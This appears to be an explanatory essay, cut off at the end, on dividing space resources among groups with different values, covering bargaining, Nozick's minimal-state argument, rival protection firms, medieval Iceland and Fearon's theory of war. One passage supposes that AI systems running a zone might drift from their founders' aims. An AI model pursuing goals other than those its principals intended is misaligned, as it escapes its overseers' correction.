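# Enforcement, conflict and long-run stability among zones with different values

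## Dividing a world by values and the ways a division can fail

People disagree about what makes a society good. Most political orders put everyone in a territory under one set of rules, but some writers on the long-term future propose giving groups with different values separate zones. A zone is a territory or share of resources that a group runs according to its own values. The division is the initial agreement or outcome that determines which group controls which zone. In much of this writing the zones are star systems and galaxies, because a civilisation that could settle other stars would have far more to share out than anyone on Earth has now.

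### Why divide at all

Zones would be unnecessary if everyone, given time and good advice, came to agree on what is worth having. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that this will happen in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They grant that people today largely agree on the worth of health, wealth and autonomy, but they think this is because those goods are useful for almost any goal. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants both favour curing disease. With enough technology, each could pursue exactly what they value, and the first might end up aiming at undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would regard as a poor sort of life.

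More reflection need not make people's values converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who both arrived at classical utilitarianism would have to agree on which experiences are best and which brains or machines produce them most efficiently. People may find objective moral truths, if any exist, too alien to act on, and without such truths it is hard to see why everyone would end up with the same values. The argument is strongest for a far future in which the easy improvements have been made, and weaker for present politics, where much disagreement is still about health and money.

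Groups with conflicting values might prefer a compromise to fighting for total victory, as Tomasik (2013) shows with a small example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wildlife habitat. If total victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, evenly matched sides can each expect 50 from fighting. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on, while keeping some of every species. The ecologists might rate this outcome at 60, so each side would get 60 for certain. Both gain because they value parts of the world differently, and each can give up what it values less.

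The same reasoning can be applied to territory in space. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, most of society holds fairly common-sense moral views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge a future by the sum of wellbeing in it. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the minority fills all the other reachable galaxies with whatever yields the most wellbeing. Each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine. The utilitarians could get nearly all the galaxies even if they were a very small minority, because the majority would be trading away something it had little use for.

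### Near resources and far ones

The essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) turns this example into a general scheme. It sorts values into two clusters. "Mundane" values, such as raising children, going to parties and being admired by one's friends, reach saturation at a human scale and concern things nearby. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, have no saturation point and do not depend on where or when the good things happen. The essay then divides the cosmos into shells around Earth. The innermost shell holds something like the present world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Shells further out hold people who live for centuries, then mechanical bodies and simulated worlds. The outermost holds matter arranged for purposes that nobody alive would recognise, possibly with no minds in it at all. If holders of exotic values receive 99% of everything, they are 99% as well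 off as if they had it all, and holders of mundane values are about as satisfied with the remaining 1%.

In the essay's bargaining example, the gain from trade comes entirely from the parties' different valuations. There is one unit of near resources and one of far resources. One party values the near unit at 100 and the far unit at 1, and the other has the reverse valuation. If they split both units evenly, each scores 50.5. If one takes everything near and the other everything far, each scores 100. Two standard rules for choosing a fair bargain both select the second outcome. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution equalises their gains in proportion. If each 100 were a 1, both parties would value near and far resources equally, and no exchange could help one without hurting the other.

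The author thinks the outcome attractive but improbable, and gives rough odds for four premises.

| Premise | What has to be true | Author's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to whoever values them most, whether by trade, bargaining, war or decree | 75% |
| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation happens | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | People with mundane values still want near resources, and people with exotic values still want far ones | 45% |
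| Persistence | The allocation lasts once it exists | 30% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. They are one person's guesses, and the author calls the multiplication naive, so their ranking is more informative than their values. Persistence has the lowest odds. The other three premises multiply to roughly 17%, and persistence reduces that to about 5%, so by the author's estimates a division of this kind, once made, would be more likely to break down than to last.

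The essay only briefly explains why a division might or might not last. It might last because the parties bind themselves by contracts or constitutions that are very hard to reverse, especially if an AI system able to make credible commitments controls the resources. Conditions might also be defence-dominant, which means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. The division might fail because agreements made now might not bind whoever exists in the far future, and a group that comes to care about a resource it gave away will try to get it back. Attacking might also take few resources. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, introduced below, raises the more basic doubt, which it credits to *On owning galaxies*, that property rights may not survive the arrival of superhuman AI.

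One reader of *Stratified Utopia* objected that the author had started from an appealing picture and worked backwards to arguments for it, and the author conceded this. The same reader raised a harder problem, which is that some people consider other people's utopias worse than nothing, however far away they are. The author replied that such clashes are rare among values people actually hold, and that those most troubled by suffering in nature would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. But the author also gave an example of a clash that more space cannot resolve. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque made way for it.

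### When division gains little

The scheme works well when one party has modest wants, but much less well when several groups all want more of the same resource without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think mutual gains are especially unlikely between people whose values are linear in resources (twice the resources are twice as good, however much one already has) and who care about the distant future as much as the present. Superficially similar values can make mutual gains even harder to find. Two people who both value worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship serves both gods.

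Two such parties can also gain only a limited amount from a deal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) puts the limit at a doubling, because if each party controls one galaxy, the best imaginable deal makes both galaxies almost perfect by both parties' standards. The bargain in *Stratified Utopia*, which takes each party from 50.5 to 100, is close to that limit. A hundredfold gain would require a good that was nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once, and there is little reason to expect one.

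This matters for the outer shells because, as a reader of *Stratified Utopia* pointed out, many people would care about happy beings in unlimited numbers, so the far region "would be divided up between many contending longtermist values". The border between near and far is then easier to draw than the borders within the far region, where nearly all the resources lie and the groups always want more.

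Unlimited wants may also be more common than they look. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that selfish preferences can be linear too. Someone might want galaxies as collector's items, more copies of themselves, or simply more than a rival has. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, which criticises a plan under which people would hold tradable claims to space resources, adds the ordinary wish to stay alive. It argues that years of life, unlike mansions, scale almost in proportion to the resources a person controls, so the owner of a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as the owner of one.

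The gains in these arguments are relative to each group keeping its own share in peace. Division also has advantages over war, but they are small for groups with linear values. Such a group values a certain half of everything as much as an even chance of the whole, so division is better only because fighting uses up resources and causes destruction. Some agents may prefer to fight despite these losses. Tomasik describes one for whom value grows with the square of the matter it controls. Half the matter gives it a quarter of the possible value, while an even chance of all of it is worth half, so it prefers the gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

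Large gains reappear when groups share some goal, even weakly. Forethought imagines a million people who own a galaxy each. Each person values simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that they all value, and cares nothing for anyone else's copies. If everyone switches to producing the common good, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes the outcome a thousand times better for each of them. But each would do better still by using their own galaxy for copies of themselves while the others switch. Governments have historically dealt with this problem through taxation, and Forethought finds voluntary substitutes surprisingly hard to design. Fully independent zones would therefore have trouble achieving the largest possible gains.

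### Four ways to fail

If the groups agree on a division and each takes its zone, the most obvious danger is that one will attack another. A group may want more than it received, or may fear its neighbour. Whether it can attack successfully depends largely on how many resources conquest takes compared with defence.

Zones with secure borders can still harm each other. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes three kinds of harm that could arise even if nobody can be conquered. Groups racing to claim empty territory might burn up much of what they are racing for. A reckless zone might trigger a physical catastrophe that spreads to all the others, such as false vacuum decay, a speculative process in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light destroys every particle it reaches. A zone might also create suffering on an enormous scale within its own borders, which outsiders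 would find intolerable but be unable to stop. A group that knows what its neighbours cannot bear could also extort them by threatening to do it. Strong defences make attack less likely, but they also protect groups that do these things.

A division can also fail because power has shifted since the groups made it, which gives the stronger party reason to demand new terms, by force if necessary. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* illustrates how fast this might happen with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. Early collectors power the mining that supplies material for later ones, so growth compounds. In one published plan, 99% of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year programme. The author estimates that an actor with a small head start would have about five times its rival's energy after some 36 years. A rival that noticed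 only four years into the compounding phase would need about 80 times the original investment to catch up, for example $40 billion against $500 million. A commenter replied that no such gap would open, because no faction with the technology would do nothing while another grew. This is a good objection for close competitors who can see each other, but a weaker one for zones that start with unequal resources or have deliberately chosen a way of life without rapid growth.

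The last danger is that the people who live in a zone, or the AI systems that run it, may slowly start to aim at something other than what the founders intended. *Stratified Utopia* describes several ways a contented inner zone could come to want distant galaxies. Its inhabitants might compete for status, or give an AI system an open-ended instruction to make as much money as possible. They might also adopt a view of physics in which "here" and "now" have no special standing. Tomasik doubts that complex, learning digital agents could keep their goals fixed for billions of years, and expects galaxies that do not communicate to diverge. Forethought considers it statistically inevitable that, with billions of galaxies each holding millions of settled star systems, some will go badly wrong. Founders could try to freeze a zone's values at the outset, but that risks lock-in, where their mistakes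 become extremely hard to correct. Changing values can also trigger the other failures, since a zone that was peaceful only because it wanted little loses that reason for peace once it wants more.

### With or without a guardian

Within a country, a government handles most of these problems. The equivalent for zones is a guardian, meaning any authority above them that can enforce rules on all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the related term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine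 that kept almost entirely out of sight.

The terms "guardian" and "singleton" overlap but are not equivalent. A guardian that faced an outside rival of equal strength would not make its world a singleton. Bostrom also allows that a moral code could form a singleton if it coordinated behaviour closely enough and spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. Such an order would have no separate enforcer, so someone could reject a guardian and still end up in a singleton.

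A guardian might address all four failures through one institution, but it might itself go bad. Bostrom observes that when a single state fails, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example, whereas a singleton has no neighbours to do any of this.

Several arrangements do not require a guardian. Zones could rely on their own defences, or on agreements that each keeps out of self-interest. Tomasik suggests mixing the factions within every galaxy so that they check one another locally, or replacing separate zones with the same negotiated compromise everywhere. Each of these might help with one or two of the dangers. It is an open question whether any of them, alone or combined, could deal with attack, cross-border harm, forced renegotiation and internal change together. The answer depends first on why groups that have something to lose go to war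 at all.

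## Schemes for a world of many societies, and whether one protector comes to dominate

Writers on earthly politics have worked out the institutions for a world of zones in more detail than writers on galaxies. Their schemes are meta-utopias, frameworks in which many societies with different ideals exist side by side and people choose among them. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, described a "framework for utopia". The political theorist Chandran Kukathas proposed a "liberal archipelago" in a 2003 book of that name, and in 2008 the blogger Curtis Yarvin proposed a "Patchwork" of small sovereign territories. Scott Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, imagined a chain of islands under a central body called UniGov. *The Archipelago* (2026), an essay on the blog Survey & Range, treats all four as versions of one idea. Life inside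 a given community might be much the same under any of them, but they differ on what, if anything, should stand above the communities.

| Scheme | Who stops invasion | Who judges disputes between communities | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for utopia | A central authority | The same authority, if the communities cannot settle the matter peacefully | People who buy protection, with help for some who cannot afford it |
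| Liberal archipelago | Overlapping authorities, none of them supreme | Authorities acting as umpires | The theory leaves this largely open |
| Patchwork | Each territory defends itself | Nobody; the owners bargain | Each territory, from charges on its residents |
| Archipelago | A joint military under UniGov | UniGov | The communities, which fund the military, and individual taxpayers |

Nozick wanted the central authority only to stop communities from invading one another, decide conflicts that they could not resolve themselves, and protect anyone who wished to leave. Within those limits a community could be as strict as its members liked. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the examples of a kibbutz without private property and a town that makes a particular form of worship central to public life. Nozick equated this framework with the minimal state, a government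 that only protects people's rights against force, theft and fraud. Bader's *The framework for utopia* therefore describes the minimal state as a meta-utopia. Nozick raises the problem of how to choose the central authority and keep it to its job, but he puts it aside because he has nothing to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. This leaves a large gap in his account of how to prevent the authority from abusing its power.

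UniGov, the government over all the communities in Alexander's story, has more to do. In the story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group big enough to found a self-sustaining colony. Every community contributes to one military, whose only job is to stop invasions. UniGov also acts against communities whose carbon emissions threaten others, keeps unwanted media out of communities that have chosen isolation, and guarantees free movement. It regulates child-rearing and teaches every child about the other islands. People who leave a high-tax community after benefiting from its schools may have to keep paying extra tax. Alexander calls UniGov a perfect night-watchman state, a government limited to preventing force, theft and a few grave harms, though he admits that the rules on children and taxes go further.

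UniGov does more than protect the right to leave, though its other duties are easy to forget. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes protecting that right as its only task. The paper recommends similar restraint for real bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would lose credibility if campaigners used it to promote unrelated causes. This is good advice about credibility, but most of UniGov's other duties address problems that freedom of movement does not solve, such as pollution spreading from one island to the others.

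*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* objects that the scheme doesn't explain who would serve in UniGov's military, who would control it, or who would write the school curriculum. The communities pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Readers replied that the Archipelago is a model for judging whether a reform is a step in the right direction, and was never meant as a constitution. That is a fair defence of the essay, but it leaves open whether UniGov would stay within its limits. Alexander doubts that the plan is practical, partly because few people move for political reasons even when moving is easy, and partly because Earth has no unsettled frontier. The second obstacle would not apply to groups that could settle other stars.

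Kukathas and Yarvin do without a supreme authority. Kukathas describes a free society as a society of societies, in which authority rests on people's acquiescence and no single power controls everyone's laws. He thinks the state should keep the peace among associations but should not try to make them just or alike. Yarvin, who wrote under the name Mencius Moldbug, would divide the world into thousands of small territories, each owned by a joint-stock company and run for profit. Residents would have no vote but could move away. Cryptographic locks on weapons would keep each territory's soldiers obedient to its shareholders, which would protect the owners against a coup but not against attack by other territories. Peace between territories would depend on deterrence and on the owners' interest in keeping valuable property intact.

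These two schemes can work only if many armed authorities can exist side by side and stay independent. Nozick argued that protectors who share a territory cannot stay independent, and that something like a state would emerge among them even if nobody wanted one.

### From self-help to a minimal state

His argument starts from John Locke's state of nature, where people have moral rights but no government, and may enforce those rights themselves. Private enforcement works badly. People who judge their own cases overestimate the harm they suffered and punish too harshly, which provokes retaliation. Neither side in a feud can be sure it is over, because it is hard to promise convincingly to stop. Some victims are also too weak to punish anyone.

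People might respond by forming associations whose members all come to each other's aid. Everyone is then permanently on call, and a paranoid or dishonest member can summon the rest for a bad cause. Members may also quarrel among themselves, and an association that stayed out of these quarrels would risk splitting into warring factions. Nozick therefore expects the associations that survive to investigate complaints before acting on them. Hiring specialists frees ordinary members from being on call and turns the associations into firms that sell protection.

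The difficult case is a dispute in which the two clients' firms reach different verdicts. If the firms fight and the same one always wins, the loser's clients will switch to the winner. If each firm wins near its own headquarters, people will move house or change firms until every territory has one protector. Evenly matched firms may instead tire of fighting and agree on a court to settle their disputes. Nozick regards firms that do this as parts of one federal legal system, so in all three cases almost everyone in an area ends up under a common authority.

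Other markets do not usually behave like this. Nozick argues that protection differs because its value depends on how strong other people's protectors are. A cheap car still gets its owner to work when the neighbours buy better ones, but a client of the second-strongest protection firm is poorly protected against anyone who has hired the strongest. Each client who moves to the strongest firm makes the weaker firms less useful to their remaining clients, so those firms decline.

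The dominant firm is not yet a state, because some people have never joined it and still punish wrongdoers by their own methods. Nozick argues that the firm may forbid them to use unreliable methods on its clients. Careless punishment is wrong because of the risk it imposes, even if the accused turns out to be guilty, just as it is wrong to play Russian roulette on someone even if the gun does not fire. Nobody may punish without first taking the best feasible steps to establish guilt, and anyone may enforce this rule, so the dominant firm claims no special right. But because it is far stronger than everyone else, it alone can act on its own opinion of which methods are reliable, which Nozick calls a de facto monopoly.

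The ban leaves outsiders unable to threaten clients who wrong them, so the firm owes them compensation. Nozick compares this to forbidding an epileptic to drive. Those who impose the ban must pay him the difference between the cost of taxis and the cost of running a car. The firm's cheapest way to compensate outsiders is usually to protect them against its own clients, at a reduced price for people who could not otherwise afford it. The firm then protects nearly everyone in the territory and has final authority over the use of force there. Nozick concludes that the firm has become a minimal state without anyone planning it and without violating anyone's rights.

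### The anarchists' reply

Nozick aimed the argument at American libertarians who thought no state could be legitimate, above all the economist Murray Rothbard and the writer Roy Childs. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, revisits their replies and distinguishes two readings of the argument: that a minimal state *could* arise without violating rights, and that one *would*. Warren accepts that a dominant firm could emerge but sees little reason to think it would, because people might buy separate services from specialised companies, as they do now with security guards and insurance, rather than sign up with one all-purpose protector.

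Rothbard called the prediction of dominance an illegitimate attempt to work out in advance what a free market would do. He thought a dominant firm was conceivable but not very likely. Childs objected to calling a federation of firms a monopoly, since by the same logic all the world's farmers together have a monopoly on food. He is right that "monopoly" is the wrong word, but farmers cannot force another farmer to obey their joint decisions. The dispute is over whether federated protectors could force another protector to obey theirs, a question economists took up later.

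The ban on risky enforcement drew the most criticism. Rothbard thought that if fear of what others might do can justify force, it can justify almost any tyranny. Warren tries to make this more precise by separating actions that begin an attack from actions that only make one more probable. A robber forcing a door does the first, and a group of known robbers meeting for pizza at most does the second. On this view, people may defend themselves against the robber at the door, but Nozick must allow force in many more cases, including those where the firm lacks information about another person's methods.

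The critics also did not think compensation could repair the wrong. The legal theorist Randy Barnett argued that paying for a violation afterwards does not make it permissible. Childs mocked the form of the payment, because people who object to living under a state receive a state's services as compensation. Warren points out that Nozick seems to let outsiders refuse the offer, but the ban on their own enforcement stays in place if they do.

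There is also the practical objection that competition might return. Discounts for outsiders give people a reason to stay outside, and if the firm raises its prices to pay for the discounts, rivals can undercut it. Nozick's partial answer is that the discounts go only to those whom the full price would disadvantage and cover only disputes with the firm's paying clients, so full membership becomes more valuable as more people hold out. But he has no such answer to a rival that copies the dominant firm's approved procedures, which gives the firm no grounds for a ban. *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (Childs 1977) argues on this basis that the whole process could run in reverse, from minimal state back to ordinary competition.

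The moral objections are serious if the aim is to justify a state. They matter less to whether one would appear, because a firm strong enough to impose an unjust ban may do so anyway. The objection about rivals is limited in the same way, because its conclusion that a dominant firm would have to tolerate competitors assumes the firm is honest.

### Cooperation and collusion

The economist David Friedman, who defended a market in protection in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), thought that many firms could coexist because fighting is expensive, and firms that expect their clients to clash can save money by agreeing beforehand on a private court. Each pair of firms can choose its own court and laws. A firm that refused to arbitrate would have to fight over every dispute and charge its clients more to cover the expense. A firm that sheltered criminals would attract the most expensive clients,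 since they would constantly injure other firms' customers. Friedman also expected there to be a very large number of firms, which would make a joint seizure of power hard to organise.

Some real markets have governed themselves in roughly this way. Stringham's *How Private Governance Made the Modern World Possible* describes the stockbrokers of seventeenth-century Amsterdam, who traded forward contracts and options that the courts refused to enforce. Brokers kept their word because a defaulter would lose the business of everyone who heard about it. In eighteenth-century London, brokers wrote defaulters' names on a blackboard in a coffeehouse, and later turned the coffeehouse into a private club with its own rules. But the only penalty for cheating was lost business. *Public Governance All the Way Down*, a reply in the same exchange, points out that people also need somewhere to live. A private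 community that charges compulsory fees and allows only one security company looks much like a state to its residents, including children born there who never signed a contract.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, doubted that protection firms could cooperate only in harmless ways. His *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994) observes that a supermarket can keep its customers during a price war with a rival, whereas no one wants a protector whose decisions other protectors ignore. Firms therefore have to belong to a network that recognises its members' judgements. To be stable, the network must be able to punish outlaw firms, by force or by cutting off relations. It could then use the same means against honest newcomers, or against members who refuse to help divide up territory and collect taxes. A network with too many firms to collude should also have too many to discipline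 outlaws.

Cowen was not reassured by a large number of firms. A country may have many police forces, but the important number is how many independent sources of final judgement it has. Many small firms might form many local networks, more like the Swiss confederacy than a united Europe, but Cowen expected even these to merge over time.

The strongest response came from Caplan and Stringham (2003), who argued in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* that Cowen had treated two kinds of cooperation as one. Some agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that each party has its own interest in keeping them. Arbitration agreements are self-enforcing because a firm that walks out has to fight. A price cartel is not, because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others. Firms might therefore be able to arbitrate disputes without being able to sustain a cartel. Caplan and Stringham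 also looked at networks in other industries. The banks that belonged to Visa and MasterCard shared a payment system and still competed for customers. When members of New England's Suffolk banking system came to resent its rules, they helped to set up a rival bank, which opened in 1858 and took many of Suffolk's clients.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, concede that fixing prices takes more organisation than arbitrating disputes, but deny that arbitration is as simple as agreeing which side of the road to drive on. In their model, two firms on opposite sides of a dispute, Able and Baker, can each challenge or back down. Each firm does best if it challenges and the other backs down, but if the other challenges, backing down is better than a fight. The game has two stable outcomes in pure strategies, one in which Able backs down and one in which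 Baker does. Both are peaceful, but the firm that backs down may be the one whose client was wronged. If the firms meet repeatedly, each has reason to fight early to establish that it does not back down, and a firm that always backs down will lose its clients.

An arbitrator can improve on this by telling the firms who should yield in each case. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which neither player gains by ignoring a shared signal as long as the other follows it. If the rulings depend on evidence, the wronged client can win and both firms can stay in business. But the outcomes in which the stronger firm always prevails remain stable too, and nothing in the model makes the fair one more likely. An organisation also has to choose the arbitrators, admit and expel members, and change the rules when necessary, and Cowen and Sutter think this organisation can be turned against outsiders.

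Suppose a newcomer called Young Guns applies to join and the network refuses. Members must then challenge Young Guns in every dispute rather than arbitrate. A member might be tempted to make a separate peace, but it would risk expulsion and might lose clients to firms that kept challenging Young Guns. The network can also stop hiring any arbitrator who works with outsiders, which makes cheating easier to detect than in an ordinary cartel. The network could use expulsion to impose rules on existing members as well. If two-thirds of the members can expel a firm, they can threaten to expel one that allows its clients to use drugs unless it adopts the prohibition that the rest enforce.

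The historical evidence is mixed. Cowen and Sutter mention medieval merchant guilds, which organised boycotts of princes who seized merchants' goods and later often kept out new competitors. The American college sports association began by writing rules to reduce violence in football and ended up limiting what colleges could give their players. The card networks and the Suffolk banks are counterexamples. But the Suffolk case is weaker evidence for protection firms than it looks, because banks could leave without being attacked and the government did not depend on the Suffolk system for its authority. A firm that left a protection network would lose the protection it needed to leave safely.

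In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, Hanson (2000) agrees with Friedman that outlaws would lose customers even without much coordinated action against them, and with Caplan that the network effects may be weak. But he is still worried enough about collusion to propose private law subject to antitrust regulation. That might well work, but a regulator able to break up a cartel of armed firms would have to be stronger than the cartel, which would make it a guardian.

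### Models of rival protectors, and the case of Iceland

Formal models suggest outcomes other than a single protector or peaceful competition. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) models rival groups that divide their effort between producing and fighting. The ratio of the resources two groups capture is (F₁/F₂)^m, where F₁ and F₂ are their fighting efforts and m measures how decisive fighting is. A group that fights four times as hard as its rival gets twice as much if m is ½ and sixteen times as much if m is 2. Independent groups can persist when m is low and each keeps enough income to survive. When m is high, a small lead in fighting effort produces a large lead in resources, and the balance between the groups tends to collapse.

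*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas, 2012) compares self-governing communities with protectors who work for profit, such as kings and mafia bosses. In its model, self-government is best for the population but has trouble surviving. The typical result is several competing lords, whose rivalry uses up everything people save by sharing the costs of protection. The population can end up as badly off as with no protector, or worse. This counts against Nozick's expectation that one protector will prevail, but it doesn't support Friedman either, because the market stays competitive and the competition harms the customers.

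Medieval Iceland comes closest to a real test. The encyclopedia entry *Friedman, David* says that Friedman's research on the country gave anarcho-capitalists, who want markets to supply law and protection, arguably their best historical example. From about 930 Iceland had a common law, courts and an annual assembly, the Althing, but no king, army or police. Each farmer followed one of about forty chieftains and could switch to another. The winner of a lawsuit had to enforce the judgement with help from friends and a chieftain. A victim too weak to do this could transfer the claim to someone stronger. A loser who refused to pay could be declared an outlaw, and anyone was then allowed to kill him.

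The system lasted more than three hundred years, but the competition in it ended sooner. Chieftaincies were property that people could buy, inherit and share, and by the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families held most of them. Where one family owned every chieftaincy in a district, a discontented farmer had no rival chieftain within reach. Historians often also point to the tithe, introduced in 1097. Chieftains who owned churches kept part of it, and this income did not depend on keeping their followers happy. The great families fought one another from about 1220, while the king of Norway recruited several of their leaders. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted his rule.

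Friedman defended Iceland's record in a 1979 article, estimating that even during the last half-century of civil war, the annual rate of killing was roughly equal to the US murder rate when he was writing. That is a good answer to the claim that statelessness means slaughter, but it doesn't address the concentration of power, which was well advanced before the Norwegian takeover. Because of the takeover, no one knows whether the families would have fought until one won or settled into separate lordships. Iceland also had one legal code and, after about the year 1000, one official religion, so its history is evidence about competing enforcers of shared rules, and zones with different values might share much less.

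### From customers to armed zones

In one outcome Nozick describes, each protector ends up secure near its own base, and a division of territory starts from that position. He expected the border between two such protectors to be about as prone to conflict as a border between states. *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* objects that he assumes territorial boundaries without explaining them, since clients and outsiders could in principle come into conflict over any distance. The objection doesn't apply to zones, whose boundaries are set by the initial agreement. But zones also lack much of the pressure towards a single protector, because a zone with a stronger neighbour keeps its land and weapons until someone takes them, whereas a protection firm disappears when its clients cancel their contracts.

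Alliances could bring the pressure back. If conquest is feasible, a weak zone has good reason to join the strongest alliance, and each zone that joins makes it more dangerous to stay out. The same spiral ruins the weaker firms in Nozick's argument. It should not start where defence is dominant, so that a zone can protect itself adequately however strong its neighbours are. How far Nozick's conclusion extends to zones therefore depends largely on how hard attack is compared with defence, which he did not need to consider for people living in the same town.

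Distance also affects the argument about collusion. Nozick's firms set up courts because their clients live among one another and quarrel all the time. Zones that rarely deal with each other would have few disputes and could settle them bilaterally, without a network that might turn into a cartel. Zones that share a star system, or a hazard that could reach all of them, would need more organisation. The drug example is more troubling for these zones, because a zone that gives in to the network's majority may have to abandon the values it was set up to protect, whereas a client whose firm gives in loses one service and may find another. The zones with the most unusual values are also the most likely to be outvoted.

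The ban on risky conduct is also harder to apply between zones. A powerful zone might forbid its neighbours to run dangerous physics experiments, or even to own certain weapons, arguing that it cannot verify their precautions. Rothbard's complaint that fear can justify almost anything applies strongly here, because zones with different values may disagree about which risks are worth taking. Under Nozick's principle, the stronger zone would owe protection to the zones it disarmed. An individual gives up very little by accepting such an offer, since one person could never have defeated the dominant firm, but an armed zone would give up a real ability to resist in return for a promise that the stronger zone might later have reason to break.

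## Why zones might fight when the balance of power shifts

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so they could both do better by agreeing to roughly the division a war would have produced and sharing what the fighting would have wasted. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two sides who know beforehand that fighting is costly still fail to make such a deal, and called this the central puzzle about war. He thought that the lack of a higher authority to stop states from fighting, which political scientists had often given as the answer, explains why war is possible but not why two parties who both lose by fighting fail to find something better.

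### The bargaining range

Suppose zones A and B are dividing territory with a total value of 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would cause losses of a to A and b to B, measured on the same scale. A can expect p − a from war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. B can expect 1 − p − b, so it prefers any split that leaves it more than that, which means A gets less than p + b. Every split that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width a + b, so it exists whenever fighting would cause any losses.

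In Fearon's example, two people can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting depends on the odds. If A would win nine times out of ten and each side would lose 10% of the value at stake by fighting, A must get at least 80%, which leaves B at most 20%. A weak zone can avoid war, but it may have to accept very little, and a division that its founders considered fair could easily lie outside the range.

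### Three obstacles to a deal

Fearon's explanations for why rational parties might still fight are private information, indivisible goods and commitment problems.

Each side knows things about its own weapons, plans and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to exaggerate its strength. If both people in the $100 example are certain they will win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge to get better terms. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing account of Japan's plan would have helped them counter it.

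Zones that could inspect one another might remove much of this danger, but better information does not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that if ignorance were the only obstacle to peace, a state that learned what its opponent wanted would always rather concede it than fight. In the 1930s the British government made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and became more willing to fight as those aims became clearer. Ignorance also explains long wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, but the fighters usually understand each other's strength quite well after a few years.

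Some goods, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to divide. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself, because the parties can add payments, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. In *Dividing the Indivisible*, Young (1994) lists eight ways to settle such disputes, including rotation, common ownership, compensation and a coin toss. He reports that countries have used nearly all of them, but that they rarely draw lots because the loser is likely to feel envy and regret. After the Second World War, the four powers occupying Vienna each ran a sector of the city and took turns chairing the council that administered the centre. In 1959 the countries with claims in Antarctica agreed to use the continent only for science.

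Powell argues that two sides can find a deal they both prefer to war even when the object they are fighting over can't be divided. A war over it amounts to a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides should prefer a lottery with the same odds and no destruction. Even the agents Tomasik described, who would rather gamble on everything than accept a safe half, should prefer tossing a coin to fighting a war. But the loser of the toss still has its weapons and may refuse to hand anything over.

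This makes indivisibility a kind of commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one would later have reason to break it. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

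Zones would be in the same position if attacking first gave a large enough advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and each side's losses from war equal 0.1 of the value in dispute. A will hold back only if peace gives it at least 0.55 of that value, and B only if it gets at least 0.5, so no split would keep both from attacking. In general, this happens when A's chance of winning depends on who strikes first by more than the two sides' combined losses. Fearon thinks so large an advantage is rare. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, they did not reason that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached.

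### When one side expects to weaken

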